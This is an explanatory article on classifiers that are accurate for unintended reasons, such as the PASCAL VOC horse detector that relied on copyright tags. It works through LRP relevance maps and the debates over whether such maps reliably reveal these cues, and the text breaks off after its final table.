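# Accurate classifiers that relied on unexpected features: documented cases and their causes in datasets and data representation

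## How can a classifier be right for an unintended reason, and what does a relevance map show?

A classifier is a computer program trained on labelled examples to assign an input, such as a photograph, to one or more classes. A Clever Hans classifier does this correctly by relying on something its makers never meant it to use. It is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Germany in the early twentieth century.

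Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, and answered questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst's experiments, published in *Clever Hans* in 1907, explained how he did it. When the questioner knew the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody present knew it, he was right in 8% of 49. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans was watching the questioner's head. People unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking a question, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

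Nobody had cheated in the case of Clever Hans, and most of the horse's answers were right. Earlier examiners went wrong because they had not alternated questions they could answer themselves with questions they could not, so the horse could read the questioner's head movement nearly every time. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found image classifiers that were also right for an unintended reason, including one that recognised some horse photographs by a copyright tag. An unintended cue is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not what the makers wanted the classifier to recognise. Other researchers write of "shortcuts" or "spurious correlations", and these terms overlap heavily in meaning. For instance, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever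 Hans* (2026) treats taking a shortcut and the Clever Hans effect as the same behaviour.

### Why a good test score does not rule it out

Developers normally split their labelled examples at random into a training set and a test set. The program adjusts its internal numbers to fit the training set, and the developers then use the test set to check how well it handles new examples. This reveals whether the program has only memorised its training images, because memorised answers don't help with new ones.

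Testing a classifier on a randomly split test set does not catch an unintended cue. A random split makes the training and test sets alike apart from chance differences, so whatever predicts the label in the training set also predicts it in the test set. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, draw a parallel with Hans, since the misleading correlation is present in both sets, much as the questioner's head was present at both the lessons and the exhibitions.

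In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position and ignore their shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures, since the objects could be classified by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing on more pictures with the original layout cannot reveal which rule the network uses.

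Average precision (AP), the usual score on image benchmarks, also doesn't show whether a classifier relies on an unintended feature. AP runs from 0 to 100% and measures how well a classifier ranks the images of one class above all the others. For example, a classifier might rank five photographs, two of them of horses, and put a horse first, a dog second and the other horse third. The share of images so far that show a horse is 100% at the first horse and two out of three, or 67%, at the second. AP is the mean of these figures, about 83%, though benchmarks differ in the details of the averaging. If the horse in third place carries a mark that only horse photographs carry, and the classifier uses the mark to move that image to second place, AP rises to 100% because the score depends only on the order of the images.

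Two kinds of test can expose the cue. Developers can test the classifier on images from a different source, where the cue is missing or indicates the wrong class. Or they can run an intervention test, in which they add, remove or alter the suspected cue and measure how the prediction changes. Pfungst removed the cue when he fitted the blinders and added it when he faked the head jerk. However, an intervention test requires someone to suspect the cue first. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, a test set with randomised object sizes would expose the rule that counts white pixels, but not a rule based on position.

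### Two origins: how people collected the data and how software encoded it

Unintended cues get into a classifier's input by two routes, and an invented example shows the difference. A seed merchant wants a program that tells clover seeds from vetch seeds in photographs. One laboratory photographs all the clover on blue trays, and another photographs all the vetch on grey trays. A program can then score 100% using tray colour alone. The cause is dataset composition, meaning which examples the dataset contains, where they came from, and what occurs together with each label.

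Suppose the merchant notices this and has every seed photographed again on one tray, with one camera, at one distance. The classifier accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software crops each photograph to the seed and enlarges the crop to that size. Vetch seeds are larger than clover seeds. A vetch seed that spans 160 pixels needs little enlarging, while a clover seed that spans 40 is enlarged more than fivefold and comes out blurred. Blur now predicts clover, although the original photographs were equally sharp. The cause here is data representation, meaning how an example is converted into the numbers the model receives. This includes resizing, padding, compression and hand-designed features.

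Lapuschkin and colleagues similarly distinguish the copyright tag, which they call a dataset artefact, from a cue created by padding images to a square, which they call a training artefact. The distinction is imperfect. In the seed case, the software produces the blur, but the blur predicts the species only because the species differ in size. The distinction still matters for repair, because mixing up the trays would not remove the blur, and ten thousand more photographs processed by the same software would have the same flaw.

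Neither route guarantees that a classifier will use the cue, because that also depends on the model's design. The network in the experiment with stars and moons had fully connected layers, in which every pixel has its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken that shortcut.

### Unintended by whom?

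Tray colour is excellent evidence in the merchant's photographs, and nothing in the dataset marks it as the wrong thing to learn. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that associating the copyright tag with horses is likewise perfectly valid within the world the dataset portrays. If the merchant only wants to sort pictures from those two laboratories, and they never change their trays, a program that reads tray colour will work well. It becomes unsuitable when a third laboratory sends in pictures, or when he wants to learn about the seeds themselves.

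Geirhos and colleagues say the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how researchers decide which correlations are spurious. In statistics a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but very few of the 65 papers in their initial sample relied on causal definitions. They identified four other grounds for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it will not hold on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does social harm. One ground can apply without another, since a cue may hold on new data and still strike everyone as irrelevant to the task.

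Causation would be an awkward criterion in any case. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Classifiers of photographs always rely on features that don't cause the label, since the pixels in a photograph don't cause the animal to be a horse.

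*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes a formal definition that divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part provides information about the answer beyond what the core part provides; in deployment, it adds none. This definition usefully includes the conditions of use, but read strictly, it seems to exclude the stars and moons example. The network used position there, even though shape alone determines the answer and position therefore adds no information, even in the training pictures. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition and offers another, based on a comparison between features. In practice, it is enough to ask what the classifier is for, where people expect to use it, and whether the cue will still be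 there and mean the same thing.

### From a score back to the pixels

Researchers can ask that only about a cue they already know exists. A relevance map can help them find a cue without guessing it in advance. It scores how much each pixel or other input feature contributed to one particular prediction, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the image. Samek and Müller note that in the extreme case a single test image can reveal a classifier's misbehaviour.

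Many of the documented cases rest on maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP works on classifiers that compute in layers. In a neural network, each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total. In most modern networks, it first replaces any negative total with zero.

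LRP starts once the classifier has produced its score for a class, where a positive score means that the class is present. The method treats that score as a quantity of relevance and sends it back the way it came:

1. The output neuron receives relevance equal to the score.
2. LRP divides the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its total.
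3. A neuron that fed several others adds up the shares that come back to it.
4. The procedure moves down a layer and repeats until it reaches the pixels.

In symbols, if neuron *i* has activation *a* and feeds neuron *k* through a weight *w*, its share of *k*'s relevance *R* is

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over every neuron *h* that feeds *k*.

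For example, suppose a neuron has inputs 1 and 4, with weights 3 and 1. The first input contributes 1 × 3 = 3 and the second contributes 4 × 1 = 4, so the output is 7. LRP divides the 7 in proportion to these contributions, so the first input gets a relevance of 3 and the second gets 4.

The gradient measures how much the output would change for a small change in each input. For this neuron it is just the weights, 3 and 1, so it ranks the first input higher, even though the second contributes more to the output. Both rankings are valid. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, stress that a linear model's gradient is the same for every input. If the first input recorded whether a photograph had a tag, then for a photograph without one, the input and its contribution would both be 0, but its gradient would still be 3.

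The neuron, now called A, can also be part of a network with one more layer. A second neuron, B, takes the same two inputs with weights −2 and 1, so its contributions are −2 and 4 and its output is 2. The output neuron takes A with weight 1 and B with weight 2, so its score is 7 + 4 = 11.

In the backward pass, A receives relevance 7 and B receives 4. A's 7 splits into 3 and 4 as before. B's 4 splits in the proportion −2 to 4. These sum to 2, so the first input receives −4 and the second receives 8.

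| | Share from A | Share from B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Second input | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 11 |

The bottom row shows that the relevance in each layer adds up to the score, so the map accounts for the whole prediction. This property is called conservation. In real networks it holds only approximately, and Samek and colleagues give two reasons. Most neurons also add a constant, the bias, which absorbs part of the relevance. In addition, one popular variant of the rule adds a small term to the denominator to keep the result of the division from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel.

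Positive relevance marks evidence for the class and negative relevance marks evidence against it. The first input supported the class through A but opposed it slightly more through B.

Conservation alone does not determine the relevance map, as Bach and colleagues acknowledge. They define LRP as a set of constraints that different rules can satisfy. Their counterexample divides the score among the inputs in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. The relevance values still add up to the score, but every input appears to support the classifier's decision.

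The rules used in practice also differ. A common rule for convolutional layers passes relevance back only through positive contributions. In the small network above, A's 7 would still split into 3 and 4, but all of B's 4 would go to the second input. The relevances become 3 and 8, which still add up to 11, but the first input now counts as evidence for the class instead of weak evidence against it. Only the rule has changed, so anyone reading a heatmap needs to know which rule produced it.

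Two other kinds of map are common. A gradient map, also known as a sensitivity map, shows how strongly a small change in each pixel would move the score. An occlusion map shows how far the score drops when each patch of the image is covered in turn. The comparison below applies the methods to the small network, where covering an input means setting it to 0.

| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
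|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | −1 | 12 | 11 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Gradient | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Occlusion | −1 | 8 | 7 |

All four methods rank the second input higher, which is somewhat reassuring, but only the LRP rows add up to the score of 11. Occlusion gives the second input 8, while the basic rule gives it 12. This is because removing the second input pushes B's total below zero and switches B off, which also removes the first input's negative contribution through B. The methods measure slightly different things, and the reasons their results differ are easy to see with two inputs but much harder to see with a hundred thousand pixels. Researchers disagree about how much a highlighted region proves.

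A relevance map also shows only where the evidence is. If the merchant's classifier relied on tray colour, a good map would highlight the tray, and anyone looking at it would see the problem. But the map could miss a reliance on blur, because it would highlight the seed, as the merchant hoped.

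## How did a horse classifier come to depend on a copyright tag?

A relevance map shows the copyright tag on the horse photographs well because the tag occupies its own area of the image. The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images labelled with 20 object classes. Researchers had tested classifiers on the benchmark for about eight years before anyone reported the tag.

The first report was *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), a preprint by Sebastian Bach and colleagues. Bach later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin, so the conference version is by Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016). He was also first author of the paper that introduced LRP and of the 2019 paper on Clever Hans predictors, which tested the horse classifier further.

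### Two classifiers with almost the same horse score

The researchers compared two classifiers. One was a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises hand-designed local features statistically and separates the classes with a linear model. It had 20 detectors, each of which scored a photograph for a different class. They trained it on the PASCAL VOC 2007 training photographs.

The other classifier was a deep neural network. Its original developers had pretrained it, meaning they gave it its initial training, on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of labelled photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on photographs from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. They tested both classifiers on the 2007 test photographs.

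| Class | Fisher vector classifier, AP (%) | Deep network, AP (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 6.32 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 9.00 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 | 12.13 |

These scores cover the whole test set. The network is 12 points better overall and 24 points better on sheep, yet the two classifiers are about level on horses, where Lapuschkin and colleagues see no statistically significant difference. (The 2016 version prints the Fisher classifier's mean as 55.99, but its own class scores average 59.99. The network's class scores average 71.76, slightly less than the printed mean.)

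In hindsight, the Fisher classifier's horse score looks odd beside its scores for the benchmark's five other animal classes (birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep). It averages 49% on those five and scores 80% on horses, while the network averages 75% and scores 82%. Something made horses far easier than other animals for the Fisher classifier, but we can't tell what it was from the scores alone. Samek and Müller describe this classifier as the competition's winning method, though the papers that analysed it describe its accuracy only as state of the art.

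### What the maps showed

For one horse photograph, LRP placed almost all of the Fisher classifier's relevance in the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked closely at that corner and found a copyright tag. The network's relevance map for the same photograph highlighted the horse.

The researchers then checked the dataset and found similar tags, at the bottom or bottom left, in about 20% of the photographs of horses. The tagged photographs came from one online repository of horse images, and both the training and test sets include some of them.

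The cue came from the dataset's composition, not from anyone adding tags deliberately. According to 2017 teaching slides from Inria, the French computer science institute, the benchmark's makers downloaded 500,000 photographs from the photo-sharing website Flickr in January 2007 and kept a random subset. Random selection does not remove an unwanted link that is already in the collection, and Samek and Müller note that the horse photographs from Flickr carried copyright marks especially often.

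People had labelled these photographs and drawn boxes around the objects. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the labellers overlooked the small print because they concentrated on the objects they expected to find. The lettering is easier for a classifier to learn than the horses are, because the tags look much alike and appear in roughly the same place, whereas horses vary in colour, size and pose.

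A single map is weak evidence about a whole class, so the researchers also averaged the maps over random samples of 47 to 177 photographs per class. The Fisher classifier's average horse map had a large share of its relevance in the bottom left corner. The network's average map had a distinct pattern around the centre of the image.

Later researchers also found the tag highlighted in the heatmaps of other models. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) used a network that learns what normal images look like and flags anything unusual. The network was trained with ImageNet photographs as normal images and PASCAL VOC photographs of horses as anomalies. In some of the horse photographs, its heatmaps highlighted the tag instead of the horse, and in others they highlighted the bars that horses jump over or the fences around the horses.

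In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), Bykov, Müller and colleagues developed a way to check how stable such a highlight is. They randomly vary a trained network, make a relevance map for each variant, and take the 5th percentile of the scores at every pixel. If that value is positive, the pixel is positive in 95% of the maps. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) applied maps of this kind to two PASCAL VOC horse photographs, and the tag kept a high relevance in both. The sample is small, but it suggests that neural networks can also learn to rely on the tag.

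### Removing the tag from a horse and adding it to a car

After the relevance map highlighted the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested its effect both by removing it and by adding it. First, they edited the tag out of a horse photograph that the Fisher classifier had recognised. The classifier then rejected the photograph, although the horse was still in it. The relevance in the corner of the map disappeared, while the rest of the map stayed the same. The same edit had almost no effect on the network's prediction or its map.

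The researchers then made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the horse detector correctly rejected. When they added the copyright tag, the detector classified the picture as a horse. They summarise this as a change from "car" to "horse", but they give details only for the horse detector. Because the Fisher classifier has a separate detector for each class, the car detector could still have recognised the car.

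The two tests are strong evidence that the tag affected the classifier's output on the pictures involved. The classifier missed a real horse when the tag was removed and detected a nonexistent one when the tag was added. However, both results rest on individual images. The meadow may also have contributed to the false detection, since horses often stand on grass, and the same tag on a car in a city street might not have changed the result.

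### Recall with and without the tag

The researchers split all the horse photographs in the test set into those with the tag and those without it, then measured recall, the share of horses that a classifier finds, for each group. The Fisher classifier's recall was considerably higher for the tagged horses, while the network's was largely the same in both groups. The researchers plotted the difference but did not state it as a number.

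Nobody altered the photographs, so this was not an intervention test. The tagged photographs all came from one source and might have been easier to classify for another reason, such as sharper focus or larger horses. The network's results are a partial check on this, because if the tagged photographs were simply easier, the network should also have done better on them, unless it was already finding nearly all the horses.

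In the same analysis, both classifiers seemed to do better on photographs that contained show-jumping hurdles, but the relevance maps supported a reliance on hurdles only for the Fisher classifier. The network's relevance was on the horses and the riders' knees. Many of these photographs show a horse from the front in mid-jump, with a tall, narrow outline, and the network recognised this view well. Splitting the photographs by hurdle could not separate the effect of the hurdles from the effect of the view.

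### How a tag on a fifth of the horses can raise a score

None of these tests measures how much of the Fisher classifier's 80.45% score came from the tag. To find out, someone would need to erase the tag from every test photograph and score the classifier again. An invented test set can at least show how large the effect might be.

The set has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show horses. Only 20 photographs carry a tag, and all of them show horses. A mediocre classifier that ignores the tag alternates other images with horses through the first 200 places, with a dog first, a horse second, a cow third, another horse fourth, and so on. At every horse, half of the images so far show horses, so the average precision (AP) is 50%.

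Now suppose that every fifth horse in this ranking has a tag, and that the classifier learns to use it. The 20 tagged horses move to the first 20 places, and the other images stay in the same order. At each tagged horse, the share of images so far that show horses rises from 50% to 100%, which alone adds 10 points to AP.

The untagged horses also contribute more to AP, even though the classifier scores them as before. The first of them used to rank second, behind the dog. It is now the 21st horse among the first 22 images, so the share of horses at that point rises from 50% to 95%. The gain shrinks further down the ranking, to almost nothing for the last untagged horse. Together, the 80 untagged horses add another 7 points, which brings AP to 67%.

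This classifier is no better at recognising horses than it was before, even though a rise from 50% to 67% would look like progress. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that the Fisher classifier "overfitted" the dataset. Overfitting usually implies a poor score on new images, but here the new images had the tags too.

The tag alone is very unlikely to explain a score of 80%. In the invented set, a classifier that recognised only the tag and ranked the other 980 photographs at random would have an AP of about 33%. The real Fisher classifier must therefore have had other ways to find the four-fifths of horse photographs without a tag. Many of these came from riding competitions, where hurdles and other equipment provided evidence. So removing the tags from the dataset would still have left other cues that are not part of a horse.

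### Boats found by their water and aeroplanes by their sky

The Fisher classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around and below them. Its average relevance map for boats was concentrated at the bottom of the image, where the water usually is, while the network's relevance followed the shape of the boat. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the Fisher classifier relied on water in almost all of the dataset's boat photographs.

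In some photographs, the boat counted as evidence against the class "boat". Where a boat was in front of the water, it hid some of the pattern that the classifier used, so that area had negative relevance on the map. A person who blocked the view of the water had the same effect, which is surprising because people appear in almost a third of the boat photographs.

The researchers also tried a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher classifier counted the image as strong evidence against a boat and predicted "aeroplane", while the network still counted the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat. This test used only one photograph, and a wreck on land differs from most boat photographs in more ways than the lack of water.

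Water is a more reasonable cue for boats than the copyright tag is for horses. Boats spend most of their time on water, whereas the tag predicts horses only because of where some of the photographs came from. Relying on water may be good enough for finding boats in holiday photographs, but not for counting boats under repair in a boatyard. Samek and Müller make a similar point about sailing boats on trailers, and add that the classifier recognised trains by their rails.

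For aeroplanes, the Fisher classifier used the sky in the top left and top right of the image. Trees that interrupted a clear sky received negative relevance, and so did parts of the aeroplane itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe this behaviour in two ways that do not quite agree. They first say that the classifier had learned to recognise aeroplanes reliably, presumably from their sharp edges, and used the sky as additional support. Elsewhere they say it had learned "uniform image background" instead of aeroplanes. The classifier probably used both the sky and the aeroplane, since a clear sky supports the class but an aeroplane also has features of its own.

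### Measuring how much relevance lies outside the object

Researchers had speculated about the role of background during the years of the PASCAL VOC competition. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed a way to measure it, using the rectangular bounding boxes that the dataset provides around each object. Their outside-inside relevance ratio, μ, compares the average relevance of a pixel outside the boxes with that of a pixel inside them:

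$$\mu = \frac{\text{relevance outside} \,/\, \text{number of pixels outside}}{\text{relevance inside} \,/\, \text{number of pixels inside}}$$

The 2019 version counts only pixels with positive relevance. For example, suppose 6,000 such pixels inside the box around a horse have a total relevance of 60 units, or 0.01 units per pixel, and 2,000 outside the box have a total of 40 units, or 0.02 units per pixel. Then μ is 0.02 divided by 0.01, or 2, which means that relevance is twice as dense outside the box, even though most of it is inside. A ratio of 1 means that it is equally dense on both sides.

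The researchers calculated μ for every test photograph that contains a given class and averaged the results.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier, μ | Deep network, μ |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Boats and aeroplanes have the highest ratios for the Fisher classifier, which agrees with the maps of water and sky. Boats are the only class with a ratio above 1 for either classifier. The network's ratio is lower on average but higher in eight of the 20 classes, including cars, chairs and sofas. Chairs, sofas and dining tables often appear in the same rooms, so features of one can help predict another. When the network uses a table as evidence for a chair, that relevance falls outside the chair's box.

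The researchers also compared μ with AP and conjectured that classifiers score better on classes where they rely more on the object. For the Fisher classifier, they drew one trend line through all 20 classes and another that left out boats and aeroplanes as outliers. The classifier scores well on these two classes while relying heavily on the background, so a high AP is most misleading for them.

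Bounding boxes are also a crude way to separate an object from its background. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane taking off, whose long body slants across the image, so a rectangle around it includes a lot of sky. If the classifier relies on that sky, μ counts the relevance as though it were on the aeroplane. The same problem would arise if a horse filled most of a photograph and its box covered the copyright tag.

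Even when relevance falls on the object, the classifier may not have learned what the whole object looks like. The Fisher classifier has a low ratio for sheep, but its maps show that it relied on the wool's texture and ignored the animal's exact shape. The network used the sheep's outline and scored 24 points higher.

The researchers used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, so part of the difference in μ between them may come from the rules. The Fisher classifier's maps are also coarser, because LRP spreads the relevance of each local feature evenly over a patch of pixels, and a patch at the edge of an object can extend outside the box. Comparisons between classes are safer within a single classifier.

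The most serious limitation of μ in this case is that it would not have revealed the copyright tag. The Fisher classifier's ratio for horses is 0.40, slightly below its average for all classes, possibly because most horse photographs have no tag. If the tagged fifth had a ratio of 1.2 and the others had a ratio of 0.2, the class average would be 0.40, which would hide the tagged photographs' high ratio. The network's lowest ratio is 0.09, for aeroplanes, yet Lapuschkin and colleagues later found that it recognised some aeroplane photographs partly by the padding at the edges of the image.

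## Does a relevance map that highlights a cue prove that the classifier uses it?

After a relevance map led researchers to the copyright tag, they edited the tag out of a photograph and checked how many horse photographs had one. Each step supports a different claim, and the map alone does not prove that the classifier uses the highlighted region.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The map highlights the region | The map, together with the method and rule that produced it |
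| The classifier's output depends on the region | An intervention test on the region |
| The region carries information about the label | A count of how often its content occurs with each class in the dataset |

All three claims were true of the Fisher vector classifier and the tag, but in other cases only some of them may be true. The tag predicted horses just as well in the photographs given to the deep network, but the network's output hardly depended on it. A map can also highlight something that the classifier ignores, and a classifier can depend on something that does not predict the label by itself.

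### Altering an image in order of relevance

Several of LRP's developers proposed a perturbation test to check whether a map ranks regions by their effect on the output. The tester divides the image into small regions and ranks them by average relevance. Starting with the most relevant region, the tester alters one region at a time, keeping the earlier changes, and records the classifier's score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly.

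For example, suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 10 for "horse", and two methods produce different relevance maps for that prediction. Altering three regions of the photograph in the order the first map ranks them reduces the score to 4, then 2, then 1. With the second map's ranking, the score falls to 9, then 8, then 2. The three scores average 2.3 for the first map and 6.3 for the second. The lower average shows that the first map ranked the influential regions higher.

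In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues ran a version of this test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 regions with the highest relevance in each photograph, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. Several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient map. So did guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

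The perturbation test provides evidence about what the output depends on, but it evaluates a method over many regions and images. A method can therefore do well on average and still be wrong about a particular tag.

### Maps that barely change when the weights are random

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the classifier instead of the image. They replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change too.

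The plain gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (*When Explanations Lie*, 2019) later confirmed that a bug in the experiment's code had kept some of these maps identical. In their own tests, guided backpropagation still produced the same map after they randomised the network's last layer, which determines the predicted class.

In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of small images of handwritten digits and clothes, then trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a digit, and the map would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

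Some methods fell in between. One of them multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. When the researchers randomised the network, the positive and negative signs in these maps became scrambled, but the outline of a bird remained visible for many stages because the calculation includes the pixel values. The researchers also found that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier, produced pictures strikingly like some relevance maps.

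They did not test LRP separately, but noted that its basic rule is equivalent to multiplying gradient by input in a common type of network without biases. In the small network used earlier to explain LRP, for example, the gradients were −1 and 3 and the inputs were 1 and 4. Their products are −1 and 12, the same values the basic rule gave.

Sixt and colleagues tested LRP and found that the result depended on the rule. Their maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical when they used the rule that passes relevance only through positive contributions. Maps for different classes differed when they used the basic rule.

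The cause is a kind of averaging. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and the rule sends 60% of each neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. The explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the left neuron, and the explanation of "dog" with all of it on the right.

| Layers passed | Relevance on the left neuron for "cat" | Relevance on the left neuron for "dog" |
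|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 52% | 48% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 49.6% |

After three layers, the starting point hardly matters. Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of positive shares converge in this way under fairly general conditions. Negative shares can prevent this convergence. For example, if each neuron sent 150% to the neuron below it and −50% to the other, the two explanations would move further apart.

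In practice, common LRP settings that give negative contributions less weight than positive ones still converged, and settings with large weights produced noisy maps. Some researchers use the basic rule in the last layers and another rule in earlier layers. On one network, this mixture let the last layers change how strongly each area was highlighted, but not which details stood out within it.

The lower layers of a network respond to edges and simple shapes, so a map that ignores the later layers could highlight an unintended cue, such as a tag's lettering, whether or not those later layers use it. This problem arises in long chains of layers, so it is less of a concern for the Fisher vector classifier than for deep networks.

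### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder and colleagues, who include Lapuschkin and Samek, wrote their 2022 paper mainly as a reply to these randomisation checks. They objected first to the scoring. Researchers usually compare the maps from before and after randomisation with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Pure noise doesn't resemble anything, so a method that produces it does very well on the check. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well.

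They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, so the lake should be blank on the map both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer in such a network, the network's class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

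Binder and colleagues accept that randomising a classifier should change its maps, but they want researchers to use the check only to detect any change, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. The result of the check also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made images containing two objects and trained networks to label only one of them. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the check.

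The reply explains well why some resemblance should remain. It is less convincing about the cat and the spaniel, because Sixt and colleagues had not randomised anything in that comparison. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests instead that such maps show the input information a network uses and do not score how much each input matters. Either way, anyone who relies on a map can make a second one for a different class and check whether the two differ.

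### Can a map reveal a cue that the user does not suspect?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built classifiers with known unintended cues. They used hand and knee X-rays, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

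They then tested whether the networks relied on the cue by adding it to images of other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the class that the cue accompanied in training. They classed a network as reliant if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

For a network that relies on the tag, the ideal relevance map of a tagged image would highlight only the tag. The researchers used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how closely the real maps resembled this ideal. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. They made the same comparison for normal networks, whose maps should not have resembled this ideal map.

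| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant | Hand X-rays, normal | Dog breeds, reliant | Dog breeds, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.)

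All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, the maps were nearly indistinguishable between the two cases, and the plain gradient maps were closer to the ideal for the normal networks. With blurred backgrounds, even the maps for networks that relied on the cue scored only 0.13 to 0.35.

To imitate a user who does not suspect the tag, the researchers used images without it to compare maps from networks that relied on the tag with maps from normal networks. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that the maps would not alert the user. By their own scale, most of these maps were only weakly similar, so the maps did differ between the two kinds of network. But a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture, and a real user has no normal network to compare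 with. The test was also harder than the horse case, where anyone who looked through enough photographs would eventually have seen a tagged one.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible unintended cues. The median ratings for a classifier that relied on such a cue were as follows.

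| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

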